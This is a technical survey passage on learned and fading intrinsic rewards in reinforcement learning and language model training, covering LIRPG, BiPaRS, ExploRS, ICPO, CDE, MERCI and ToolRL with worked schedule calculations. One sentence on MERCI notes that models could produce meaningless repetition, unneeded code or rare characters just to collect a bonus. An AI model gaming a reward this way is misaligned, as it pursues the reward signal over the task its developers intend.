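The first factor is the usual policy gradient, computed from the task reward alone. The second is how much a change in the learned reward would have shifted the update:

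∇_η θ′ = αβ (Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ ∇_η r_η(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ),

where the sum runs over the steps i from t onwards. A strict version would need a fresh episode with the new policy to estimate the first factor. LIRPG reuses the old episode and corrects for the difference between the two policies, as DeRL does.

The two-action problem from the discussion of entropy illustrates these equations. The actions give task rewards of 1 and 0.8, and d is the learned reward for the better action minus the learned reward for the worse one. Here α and β are 1, and the agent updates on exact averages. If it picks each action half the time, raising d by a small amount raises the task return after the next update by 0.025 times that amount. If it already picks the better action 99% of the time, the factor is only 0.00004. Because the effect is positive at every value of d, including zero, the outer loop keeps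 raising d, more and more slowly, and never brings it back to zero.

This does no harm here, because the learned reward favours the action that is also best for the task. The outer objective does not penalise the size of the learned reward, so any reward that leads to the best policy is as good as a reward of zero.

However, the outer loop can only correct what the agent has experienced. In the earlier example of a nearby exit worth 0.6 and a distant one worth 1, the learned reward for the nearby exit grows while the agent knows only that one. Once it reaches 0.5, the combined reward for the nearby exit is 1.1. If the agent then finds the distant exit, the combined reward still favours the nearby one until the outer loop has lowered the learned reward enough.

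### What LIRPG achieved, and what remained at the end

Zheng, Oh and Singh added LIRPG to A2C in 15 Atari games and trained for 50 million steps, with five runs per game. LIRPG agents did better than plain A2C in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine. In every game except Space Invaders and Asterix, they also beat agents that received a constant bonus for staying alive.

The size of the gain is uncertain. For each game, the researchers tried six weights from 0.003 to 0.05 and four values of another setting and reported the best result, while plain A2C kept its default settings. They also picked games in which A2C did well but could still improve.

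The learned reward had no decay schedule. The outer loop's step size fell linearly to zero over the run, but this only stops the reward network from changing and does not shrink its output. When the researchers took the network from the end of a good run and continued playing for 100,000 steps, its rewards for most actions still varied a lot with the state.

The network's last layer kept each intrinsic reward between −1 and 1. For this range and γ = 0.99, the bound from the first section implies that the best policy for the combined reward can lose at most 10 in discounted task reward at a weight of 0.05, and at most 0.6 at a weight of 0.003. The game rewards were also clipped to between −1 and 1 per step.

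The robot experiments used PPO and five simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. To make the task reward sparse, the researchers accumulated it and gave it to the agent every 20 steps. Over ten runs per robot, LIRPG improved on PPO for four robots and did worse for Ant. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* set the learned reward's weight to 1 and multiplied the task reward by 0.01. This gives the same best policy as an unscaled task reward and a learned-reward weight of 100.

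In another test, the inner loop used only the learned reward, and only the outer loop used the task reward. The agents did about as well as before on three robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. Fading the learned reward to zero in this version would leave the policy with no reward.

### Learned weights that can change sign

A designer may already have an extra reward but not know whether it is any good. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the outer loop decide. Their method, BiPaRS, trains the policy on

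r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a),

where r is the task reward, f is the given extra reward and z is a learned weight that may differ between states and actions. They propose three ways to estimate how z affects the policy. One gives the weight to the policy as an input, one looks back through a single policy update as LIRPG does, and one also carries forward the effect of earlier updates.

They tested BiPaRS with PPO in cart-pole, where episodes last at most 200 steps, over 20 runs of 1.2 million training steps. All weights started at 1. In the first test, the extra reward f gave 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction that rights the pole. With continuous force, the average weight rose to 1.5 and 1.8 for the two methods that look back through policy updates. With only fixed pushes to choose from, PPO alone reached about 170 steps, and the agents with the extra reward reached almost 200. BiPaRS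 therefore increases the weight of a good reward rather than fading it out.

In the second test, f gave −0.1 whenever the pole moved closer to upright. Agents that added this reward unchanged did badly throughout, as did agents using DPBA, the flawed method that turns advice into a potential. BiPaRS learned negative weights, which reverse the advice. A weight of −1, for example, turns the penalty of 0.1 into a reward of 0.1 for moving the pole closer to upright. With continuous forces, the two versions that work back through updates reached about 180 steps, and the one that gives the policy the weight as an input reached 130. When Hu and colleagues trained new policies using the weights learned in this test, the agents learned faster and ended up performing better than PPO alone.

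Unlike PIES, BiPaRS does not need a designer who knows whether the advice is good, although its agents perform worse while they learn this. The weight on the extra reward can pass through zero but usually does not stay there. As in the two-action problem, the outer gradient at zero is usually nonzero, because either adding or subtracting a little of the extra reward would help. The weight should settle near zero only where the extra reward is irrelevant to the task.

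When the extra reward was entirely helpful or entirely harmful, agents that used a single learned weight for all states learned better and faster than agents that used BiPaRS, which learns a separate weight for each state. BiPaRS did better when the reward was helpful with the pole leaning right and harmful with the pole leaning left.

### A learned reward with a count bonus

The outer loop learns nothing until the agent earns some task reward. If every return in the experience is zero, the estimated gradient for η is zero too. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022) therefore combined a learned reward with a count bonus in a method called ExploRS. As Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes it, the agent trains on the task reward, plus a learned reward, plus

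c/√((c/B)² + n),

where n is the number of visits to states of the same type, B is the bonus at zero visits and c sets how slowly it falls.

Devidze compares the parts in a row of states that stretches 20 states to the right of the start and 40 to the left. The only reward is 1 for stepping off the right-hand end. For a simplified learner, the theorem gives these numbers of steps before the agent has learned the best policy:

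| Extra reward | Steps |
|---|---|
| None | at least 524,288 on average |
| Learned reward alone | at least 524,288 on average |
| Count bonus alone | 1,240 |
| Both | at most 62 |

The learned reward alone doesn't help because the agent still has to find the right-hand end by chance. With the count bonus alone, the agent finds it, but the bonus keeps drawing it elsewhere afterwards. With both, the agent needs about as many steps as there are states.

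Experiments on the same row of states, with 5% of moves going wrong, support the same conclusion. Over 20 runs, ExploRS did better than the count bonus or the learned reward alone, with both policy gradient and Q-learning agents. When the researchers added a distracting reward of 0.01 on the left, agents with a learned reward but no count bonus could fail or settle on a worse policy. One of these agents used Devidze's own adaptation of LIRPG, which computes the gradient differently from the original.

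Only the count bonus in ExploRS fades. The update for the learned reward depends on each action's advantage, the amount by which the action's task value exceeds the average for the current policy. If the policy is worth 0.5 in some state and an action there is worth 0.7, the learned reward for that action rises in proportion to 0.2. Once the agent almost always takes the best action, that action's advantage is close to zero, and the agent takes the others too rarely to change their rewards much. The updates therefore shrink toward zero, and the learned reward keeps the value it has reached.

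### When the task reward is not the best one to train on

In work from 2009 and 2010 on the optimal reward framework, which LIRPG builds on, Singh, Lewis and Barto argued against the assumption above that a learned reward should eventually disappear. They defined the best reward for an agent as the one that leads it to collect the most task reward when learning in its particular environment. The task reward itself would be enough for an agent with unlimited experience and computation, but a different reward can compensate for the limits of real agents.

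Singh and his colleagues found good rewards by trying every candidate in a set, which works only for simple rewards. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) instead used gradient ascent to find rewards for agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead.

A simplified planner of this kind shows why fading can hurt. Suppose the agent stands at the closed end of a corridor, the goal is ten steps away, and the agent compares all plans up to three steps long. Every plan is worth zero until it is within three steps of the goal. If it breaks ties at random, it takes an average of 59 steps to arrive. With an extra 0.01 for each step towards the goal and −0.01 for each step back, it takes ten. This planner stores nothing from one trip to the next, so if the designer removes the extra reward after a million steps, the next trip again takes an average of 59. (A reward from a potential could guide the planner in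 the same way and would not need to fade.)

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, a paper that also has Singh as a co-author, extended the framework to a whole lifetime of learning. A new agent with random parameters begins each lifetime and trains on the learned reward alone. The outer loop adjusts that reward over many lifetimes to raise

J(η) = E[G_life],

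the task reward that an agent collects from its first episode to its last, averaged over starting policies and tasks. The reward network has a memory of everything that has happened in the lifetime, so it can pay differently before and after a discovery.

One of their tasks is a good example because it keeps changing. Objects A and C give rewards of 1 and −1, and the two values swap after every 250 episodes of a 1,000-episode lifetime. A third object, B, always gives −0.5, but the calculation below leaves it out. Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose A or C at first and makes one exact policy gradient update per episode with a learning rate of 1.

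- Trained on the task reward, the agent chooses the better object 99.9% of the time by the first swap. After the swap it hardly ever tries the other object, so it needs more than 250 updates to get back to an even split. By then the values swap back. It loses in the second and fourth periods what it earned in the first and third, and its total for the lifetime is about 0.
- Suppose instead that the agent trains on a reward that pays the same for both objects as soon as the policy picks the better one 90% of the time. This stops the policy from becoming more certain. After each swap, the agent needs about four updates to return to an even split. It earns about 780 over the lifetime, out of a possible 1,000.

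The second agent needs the altered reward for as long as the swaps continue. The reward that Zheng and colleagues actually learned began to penalise the agent's current choice a few episodes before each swap. This made the policy more random before the swap, and the agent recovered faster than agents trained on the task reward. A constant entropy bonus could give some of the same protection, but it would not be timed to the swaps.

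Their learned reward could also stop encouraging exploration. In Empty Rooms, the agent looks for an invisible goal that stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal. After that, it encouraged only returning to the goal, because it had been learned over earlier lifetimes with one goal each. A count bonus and the ICM bonus kept drawing agents away from the goal after they had found it. Averaged over 30 runs, new agents learned faster with the learned reward than with the task reward or the count bonus. No schedule for β could match the timing of the switch from exploring to returning, because it depends on when the agent finds the goal.

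Another task shows why the outer loop has to count the whole lifetime. At the start of each lifetime, A gets a fixed value drawn evenly from −1 to 1, and C gets one from 0 to 0.5. An agent that always picks C earns 0.25 per episode on average. If it tries both once and then keeps the better one, it earns about 0.40 per episode from then on. Trying A instead of C loses 0.25 on average, which the agent makes up within two more episodes, but an outer loop that scores each episode separately counts only the loss. Zheng and colleagues found that scoring the whole lifetime helped on this task. LIRPG scores single episodes, and they give this as one reason it cannot learn to explore across episodes.

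The strength of the argument against fading depends on what limits the agent. If the agent lacks experience, more training removes the limit, and a reward that compensated for it can then hinder the agent. If the agent cannot look far enough ahead or unlearn fast enough, the limit remains, and fading the reward returns the agent to an objective that it pursues badly. Another drawback of the framework is that a lifetime reward takes many lifetimes to learn. RL², a method that passes on a whole learned policy, did better than the learned reward in the same small worlds. The learned reward did better when the researchers swapped the meanings of the agent's actions, and it also worked for a Q-learning agent that they had not used to train the reward.

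### Putting a schedule on top of an outer loop

A designer might still want to fade a learned reward with an external schedule. The reasoning below is based on LIRPG's update equations, and none of the experiments described here tests it.

The learned reward affects the policy only through the product of β and the network's output. When β falls, the outer loop can restore the product by raising the output. For example, suppose the outer loop settles where the learned reward adds 0.3 to the combined reward for some action. If β is then halved, the outer loop can keep that contribution at 0.3 by doubling the output.

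| Bonus weight β | Output needed for an effect of 0.3 | Effect if the output cannot exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 0.01 |

If the learned reward's output has no limit, β no longer measures how much the extra reward matters. The bound βB/(1 − γ) does not help, because the largest output B grows as β shrinks. With a limit like the one in LIRPG, β measures the reward's influence again, but only after β has dropped below the effect that the outer loop would otherwise maintain.

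β also affects the speed of the outer loop, because the outer gradient contains it as a factor. With plain gradient steps, the output moves in proportion to β and its product with β moves in proportion to β², so at β = 0.1 the product responds 100 times more slowly than at β = 1. LIRPG used the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradient. This largely cancels the factor in the gradient, so the product responds only about ten times more slowly.

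For example, if the output can rise by at most 0.001 per outer update and β falls linearly over 10,000 updates, the outer loop can hold the effect at 0.3 until β is about 0.17. The reward then drops to zero over the last 17% of the run instead of fading over the whole run as the designer planned. Capping the output at 1 makes the drop begin when β reaches 0.3, which gives the policy almost twice as long to adjust. A designer could also freeze the reward network before starting the fade, or penalize the size of β times the output in the outer objective. If β reaches exactly zero, the learned reward has no effect, whatever its size.

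The closest recent experiment on a fading learned reward is by Malomgré and Simoens, whose autoencoders learn from an expert's states. These networks do not respond to the agent's return, so they cannot counteract the fading schedule, and the experiment provides little evidence about rewards with an outer loop. Other recent methods have an outer loop but no fade. *SuS* (2026) learns the weights of two intrinsic rewards during training. One favours consistent strategies and matters more early on, while the other favours new strategies and matters more later. This changes the mix of rewards without removing them.

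The outer loop in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains a model to propose reward functions, scoring each one by how well the resulting policy does on held-out tasks. Validation and test scores rose over the outer steps on text-based household tasks and two sets of maths problems. Progress was steadier in maths, which the paper attributes to the proposer finding that the reward for a correct answer drives most of the learning there. An outer loop can thus move towards the task reward without a schedule if extra rewards add little.

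*Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) offers indirect evidence on how to time a fade. It trains a language model with guidance from a smaller teacher model and ties the weight of that guidance to the student's progress. The guidance is not a learned reward, but the paper compares the adaptive weight with fixed schedules. Across three sets of tasks, the average success rate with the adaptive weight was 6% higher than with a linear fade, 8% higher than with a cosine-shaped fade and 12.5% higher than with a stepwise fade. A linear fade that ended at the same point as the adaptive one still fell well short, so choosing the right end point was not enough to match the adaptive weight.

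## Fading bonuses in language model training

Since 2025, researchers have added several extra rewards to language model training, including the fading guidance in *Guide, Then Let Go*. They have rewarded models for unlikely answers, unfamiliar text and correct formatting, usually with a weight that changes during the run. These runs often last only a few hundred training steps, so a reward has little time to fade to zero.

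### Training on checkable answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. For a maths question, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known solution and give a task reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

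In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model answers each question several times. The advantage of an answer with reward R is

A = (R − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of five answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. The update makes tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in the others less probable. If all five answers are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

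### How the answers lose variety

Each update strengthens whatever has just worked, so the model samples similar answers more often and has fewer alternatives to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps in a model that learned to use a search tool. If the model were choosing between two tokens, its chance of picking the less likely one would have fallen from about 5% to about 1.3%. Researchers call a severe drop entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three influences on it: how far each update may move the policy, how many updates reuse the same answers, and how varied the training questions are.

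The loss shows up when a model gets many attempts at a question. In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO to write database queries. On unfamiliar databases, the accuracy of its most probable answer rose from 69.0% to 74.7%, but the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in 16 samples fell from 94.6% to 82.9%. In a maths model, extending GRPO from 120 to 260 steps raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 41.0% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once from 65.8% to 61.6%.

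### ICPO's bonus for less confident answers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ICPO*, add a bonus for right answers that the model itself considers relatively unlikely. For each answer they compute ℓ, the logarithm of the average probability that the model gave to its tokens. An ℓ near zero means high confidence. They rank the answers in a group from least to most probable and give answer k the score

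S(k) = δ × (Σ ℓ(j)/ℓ(k) − ℓ(top)),

where the sum runs over the answers j that are more probable than k, ℓ(top) belongs to the most probable answer, and δ is a constant (0.4 for their main model). The combined reward is

R + β × min(S, |R|/2).

The paper writes the weight β as ω. A right answer in the required format has R = 1, and a wrong one in that format has R = 0.1. GRPO then computes advantages from the combined rewards. An example from the paper, with β = 1, shows the effect:

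| Answer | ℓ | Score S | Combined reward | Advantage without bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −0.583 | 0.574 | 0.15 | −0.82 | −0.80 |
| Right | −0.407 | 0.414 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| Right | −0.216 | 0.363 | 1.36 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Wrong | −0.135 | 0.168 | 0.15 | −0.82 | −0.80 |
| Wrong | −0.050 | 0.020 | 0.12 | −0.82 | −0.85 |

The less confident of the two right answers gains a little, and the most confident wrong answer loses a little. (The paper prints −0.90 for the last advantage, but the advantages in a group must sum to zero.) Very improbable answers earn little. In another example, a right answer with ℓ = −2.356 scores 0.16, less than a more confident right answer, because its ratios are small. Wang and colleagues want this, since such answers may be noise.

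A weakness of the score is that it depends on rank, so two answers with almost the same probability can get very different bonuses. In that second example, answers with ℓ of −0.286 and −0.287 score 0.32 and 0.72. The cap of |R|/2 made their rewards equal because both were wrong, but it would not have done so if they had been right.

The bonus also does not vanish by itself. If the model becomes more confident in all its answers and every ℓ halves, the ratios stay the same and the score barely changes. The cap does not guarantee that the best policy earns the most reward. Suppose a familiar method is right 95% of the time and scores 0.02, while a rarer method is right 80% of the time and scores 0.4. At β = 1, the rarer method earns an average of 1.15 and the familiar one 0.98. The familiar method earns more only when β is below about 0.44. The rarer method would, however, lose its bonus once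 it became common.

### Four schedules for one bonus

Wang and colleagues compared schedules on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it for 500 steps on about 78,000 questions outside mathematics, with five answers per question. Their preferred schedule raises the weight gradually over the first 40% of the run and then lowers it linearly. They include the warm-up because, they reason, the model's answers vary so much early in training that an improbable one may be worthless. The other schedules leave out the warm-up, the fade or both.

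Each cell gives the average accuracy on four general benchmarks, then on three maths benchmarks. Without a bonus, GRPO scored 54.7 and 49.7.

| | Weight held | Weight faded |
|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | 55.4 and 49.5 | 56.1 and 50.5 |
| Warm-up | 56.4 and 50.6 | 57.2 and 51.9 |

Warm-up followed by a fade did best on both averages. Warm-up followed by a constant weight beat the linear fade without warm-up, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the fade is essential. On the general benchmarks, the warm-up added about 1.1 points and the fade about 0.8.

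The differences are small, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The fade after warm-up added 1.3 points to the maths average, and 1.1 of those came from AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. The AIME24 score rose from 20.0 to 23.3, equivalent to solving one more problem. Wang and colleagues chose 40% as the turning point because entropy looked suitable between 20% and 40% of GRPO training. They say their appendix tests this choice, but it contains no such test.

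The evidence for the whole method is stronger. With warm-up and fade, ICPO beat GRPO on the general benchmarks for all seven models in the table and on maths for five of them.

| Model | General: GRPO | General: ICPO | Maths: GRPO | Maths: ICPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 2B Instruct | 32.4 | 33.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.4 | 47.1 | 30.6 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.8 | 46.7 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
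| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 | 57.2 | 49.7 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61.1 | 61.8 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.9 | 57.8 | 50.2 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5 | 58.3 | 49.9 | 53.2 |

### A small weight can have a full effect

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel the effect of fading the bonus. Suppose all five answers in the example above are right. The task reward alone would give each of them an advantage of 0. With the bonus at β = 1, the advantages range from 1.19 for the least probable answer to −1.56 for the most probable one. At β = 0.01, the differences between the rewards are 100 times smaller, but so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same. They disappear only when β reaches zero or becomes so small that the tiny constant many programs add to the standard deviation matters.

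Groups in which all five answers are right become more common as the model improves. If it answers a question correctly 90% of the time, all five answers are right 59% of the time. The fade therefore mainly weakens the bonus in mixed groups, where the task reward already dominates, while the pressure against the model's most probable right answer continues in groups where every answer is right. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this consequence of their formulas. They say the weight falls to "its minimum", but the text does not give its value.

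One ICPO experiment tested the bonus where the task reward gives no guidance, using only training questions for which the answers in a group had all been right or all been wrong. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 51.0 to 68.5 with ICPO and to 56.2 with GRPO. (GRPO could still learn something, probably because later groups on the same questions were mixed.) The persistent effect may therefore be useful, but lowering β to 1% does not necessarily remove 99% of the bonus.

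### Removing the bonus abruptly

*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler "perplexity bonus", the average of −log π over an answer's tokens, where π is the probability the model gave each token. Unlike an entropy bonus, it depends on which tokens the model picked. *CDE* also caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward.

The experiments use Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with GRPO and tested on four maths benchmarks. One schedule, the staircase, keeps the bonus weight high early on and then removes the bonus abruptly. The last column gives the share of AIME24 problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

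| Schedule | Average accuracy | AIME24, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 | 41.9 |
| Constant weight | 48.2 | 39.0 |
| Linear fade | 48.7 | 40.4 |
| Cosine-shaped fade | 49.7 | 44.9 |
| Staircase | 50.6 | 48.5 |

A constant bonus did not raise the average, and entropy kept fluctuating under it. Dai and colleagues attribute the staircase's advantage to its strong early exploration, which the gentler fades weaken too soon. Another possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is the division by the standard deviation. It may keep a linearly fading bonus almost fully effective in uniform groups until the end, while the staircase stops the bonus outright.

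In both these results and the ICPO comparison, a constant weight from the start was the worst way to use the bonus. But Wang and colleagues found that starting the bonus at full strength did harm, while Dai and colleagues found that it helped, though they did not test a warm-up.

The gaps are again small. The staircase's average is 0.9 above the cosine fade's and 1.9 above the linear fade's, and the table gives one score per schedule with no spread. Another experiment in the same paper suggests how noisy a single benchmark can be. With four value estimators, changing how much data each one saw barely changed the average (48.4 and 48.5) but moved accuracy on AIME24 from 18.1 to 21.5.

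### Count bonuses for text

Dai and colleagues first tried converting each answer into a list of numbers, sorting the lists into cells and counting the visits to each cell. Most answers landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts could not distinguish one line of reasoning from another. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) also describes plain counting as unsuitable for such large spaces of answers, and builds a novelty bonus from the model's internal representations instead.

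MERCI, a method by Zhang and colleagues, uses a second network to estimate how often the language model has visited a state. Each time the language model produces a token, the second network receives a new list of 20 random coin flips, each +1 or −1, as its target for that point in the text. It cannot predict the flips, so its best output for a state it has seen n times is the average of the n lists. The square of such an average is 1/n on average, for example 1 after one visit and 0.01 after 100. The network's squared output therefore serves as an estimate of 1/n, and similar states share their counts.

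A bonus built on 1/n normally fades by itself. But MERCI normalises the bonus within each group of answers, much as Nguyen and Nguyen did within each batch. This keeps the bonus from shrinking, so it needs a schedule to fade.

The weight rises for 10 steps, then falls along a cosine curve until step 200, after which it stays at 10% of its maximum. The maths runs ended earlier, at step 120 with GRPO and step 160 with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. By the schedule's formula, the weight was still at 44% of its maximum when the GRPO runs ended and 19% when the DAPO runs ended. Zhang and colleagues did not compare this schedule with any other.

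| Maths, average over six benchmarks | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.5 | 65.8 |
| GRPO with MERCI | 42.2 | 67.4 |
| DAPO | 42.2 | 66.9 |
| DAPO with MERCI | 44.9 | 69.0 |

In the database task, GRPO lowered the share of unfamiliar questions solved at least once in 16 attempts from 94.6% to 82.9%. With MERCI, the share was 85.6%, which makes up less than a quarter of that drop.

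Unlike ICPO, MERCI adds its bonus after GRPO has computed the advantages, so lowering the bonus's weight weakens it. MERCI also caps the bonus according to the size of the advantage. When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, the advantages are zero and so is the bonus.

Zhang and colleagues stopped the GRPO runs at 120 steps because longer training reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once. They extended plain GRPO, but not MERCI, to 260 steps, so it is unknown whether the gain in variety would have lasted once the bonus had faded to zero. They also filtered out bonuses for meaningless repetition, unnecessary code and rare characters, which a model might produce just to collect them. Without this filter, average accuracy was 38.9, worse than with no bonus.

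### From format to correctness

An extra reward can also target an easier part of the task. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained models to call external tools, such as a search engine or a program that books tickets. The model earned a format reward for producing the required sections in the right order, and a correctness reward for using the right tool, parameter names and values. Because the model can learn the format quickly, they tried giving the format reward more weight early in training.

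The table compares the schedules by the range of the format reward relative to that of the correctness reward, calculated from the paper's formulas. The last three columns give overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark.

| Schedule | Ratio at start | Ratio at end | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 | 46.2 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
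| Fixed, less weight on correctness | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 39.5 | 51.8 | 42.5 |
| Two stages, switch at step 30 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 12 | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.3 |
| Gradual | 1 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 45.7 | 53.8 | 46.9 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that gradual shifts help learning and abrupt ones harm it, the opposite of what Dai and colleagues found. But the gradual and abrupt schedules also differ in their starting and final ratios, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed. The gradual schedule scored higher than the fixed weights on two models and slightly lower on the third, and again no score comes with a measure of spread.

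The format reward also differs from an exploration bonus because the designer wants the behavior it rewards. A badly formatted tool call may not run, so there is less reason to remove the reward, and none of the schedules removed it.

A poor balance of rewards hurt the smallest model. When no available tool suited the request, it recognised this 56% of the time with fixed weights, 57% with the gradual schedule and only 11% with the two-stage one. Rewarding longer reasoning also lowered its overall accuracy, from 46.2 to 33.2 with a bonus for reasoning of up to 512 tokens, and to 28.5 when the target length doubled over the run. *MATCH* (2026) describes a later method, Tool-Zero, that also uses a schedule but changes how strictly it judges the parts of a tool call as training proceeds.

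### What remained at the end of training

In all four studies, the benchmarks scored the final models on correct answers or tool calls, without the training bonus, so the scores are a fair test of task performance, including any finite-budget bias. But only the staircase schedule, as Dai and colleagues describe it, removed the bonus and then continued training, so only that run could show what a model does after the bonus is gone.

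Dai and colleagues come close to testing whether the behaviour their bonus rewards persists after the bonus is removed. The average perplexity bonus over sampled answers estimates the policy's entropy, so a plot of entropy during training tracks that behaviour. They report that the bonus reduced entropy collapse and that entropy was steadier with the staircase than with a constant weight. They do not analyse whether, after the removal, the model still favoured unlikely answers more than a model that had never received the bonus. Some persistence would be welcome here, as long as it consisted of varied correct answers.

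*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separates helpful tool calls from unnecessary ones in models that can zoom in on part of an image. It compares questions that a model fails without the tool with questions that it already answers correctly without it. A constant bonus of 0.1 for right answers that used the tool substantially increased tool calls on both kinds of question. Repeating the comparison after fading the bonus to zero would show whether the unnecessary calls stop.

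## How long a policy takes to unlearn a bonus

In the goal-and-loop problem, a short calculation gives the exact time a policy needs to unlearn a bonus. The goal is worth 1 and circling forever is worth 2β, so the goal is the better choice once β is below 0.5. An agent that learned to circle while β was high must still unlearn circling, which can take the rest of the run.

### An exact formula for two actions

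Suppose the agent makes this choice once per episode and learns from exact values using the plain policy gradient that Mei and colleagues analysed. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) derive the same update and blame one factor, the action's probability, for its slow response to changing rewards.

Let p be the probability of choosing the goal, and let d be the preference for the goal minus the preference for the loop. Then d is the log-odds of the goal, and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The goal's reward exceeds the average by (1 − p)(1 − 2β), and the loop's falls short of it by p(1 − 2β). With a learning rate of 1, one preference rises by p(1 − p)(1 − 2β) and the other falls by the same amount, so each update changes d by

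2p(1 − p)(1 − 2β) = (1 − 2β)/(1 + cosh d).

If the updates are small enough to treat time as continuous, multiplying by 1 + cosh d and integrating from d = 0 gives

d + sinh d = ∫₀ᵗ (1 − 2β(s)) ds.

The right side is the accumulated reward gap, which is the goal's total advantage over the loop since training began. The left side rises with d and is zero only at d = 0. The policy therefore returns to even odds only when the accumulated gap is back to zero, so the goal's later advantage must cancel all of the loop's earlier advantage.

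If β falls linearly from 1 to 0 over N updates, the accumulated gap after t updates is −t + t²/N. It reaches its minimum of −N/4 at update N/2 and returns to zero at update N. The goal is the better choice from update N/2 on, but the policy doesn't return to even odds until update N. With N = 1,000, the agent goes to the goal 0.2% of the time at update 500, 0.3% at 750, 0.6% at 900 and 6% at 990. It reaches 50% at update 1,000 and 99% after another 54 updates.

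A higher learning rate does not make the policy return to even odds sooner, because it multiplies the accumulated gap by a constant and so doesn't change when the gap is zero. The result also holds if the agent decides on every lap instead of once per episode, because the left side of the formula, though then a different function of d, is still zero only at d = 0.

### Recovery times for different schedules

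The two choices are equally good when the bonus weight β is 0.5. The goal becomes the better choice once β falls below 0.5, but the policy recovers later, when the average of β since the start falls to 0.5 and the accumulated gap is zero. If β has already reached zero by then, the recovery time, counted from the start, is the sum of all the weights divided by 0.5.

The table applies this to a run of 1,000 updates. Numbers above 1,000 assume that training continues with β at zero.

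| Schedule for β | Goal becomes the better choice | Policy back at even odds | Goal chosen 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear from 0.75 to 0 | 333 | 667 | 761 |
| Linear from 1 to 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,054 |
| Linear from 2 to 0 | 750 | 2,000 | 2,054 |
| 1 for 250 updates, then 0 | 250 | 500 | 554 |
| From 1, halving every 100 updates | 100 | 230 | 309 |
| From 2, halving every 100 updates | 200 | 566 | 624 |
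| 1/√(1 + t/100) | 300 | 800 | 951 |

If β starts at 2 and training stops when it reaches zero, the bonus is gone, but the agent chooses the goal only about once in 2,000 tries. The finite-budget bias is then almost the whole value of the task. A discount factor closer to 1 makes this worse. With γ = 0.99, the loop is worth 20β, so after a linear fade from β = 1, the policy returns to even odds between the loop and the goal only after ten times the length of the fade.

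Lowering the learning rate during training, a common practice, also delays recovery, because the late updates that favour the goal then get less weight than the early ones that favoured the loop. If the learning rate and β both fall linearly from 1 to 0 over 1,000 updates, the weighted gap ends at −167 and never returns to zero. The final policy chooses the goal 0.3% of the time.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, proved a related result for discrete updates rather than continuous time. After n updates towards one of two actions, the agent needs at least n updates with the opposite rewards to return to where it started. They attribute this to the symmetry of the policy gradient, which treats learning and unlearning alike. They also studied an update that ignores the size of the rewards and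 raises the probability of the action with the highest current value. At a learning rate of 1, it undoes 1,000 wrong updates in at most 9. But with more than two actions it can temporarily make the policy worse, and neither it nor their corrected version is suited to learning from sampled actions.

### Natural gradient and averages

Natural policy gradient leaves out the factor p, so with a learning rate of 1 each update changes d by 1 − 2β and d equals the accumulated gap. The break-even time is therefore the same, but the agent then recovers faster, going from even odds to 99% in about 5 updates instead of 54. Before break-even, its policy is far more extreme. With N = 1,000, d reaches −250 at the halfway mark, so the chance of choosing the goal is negligible.

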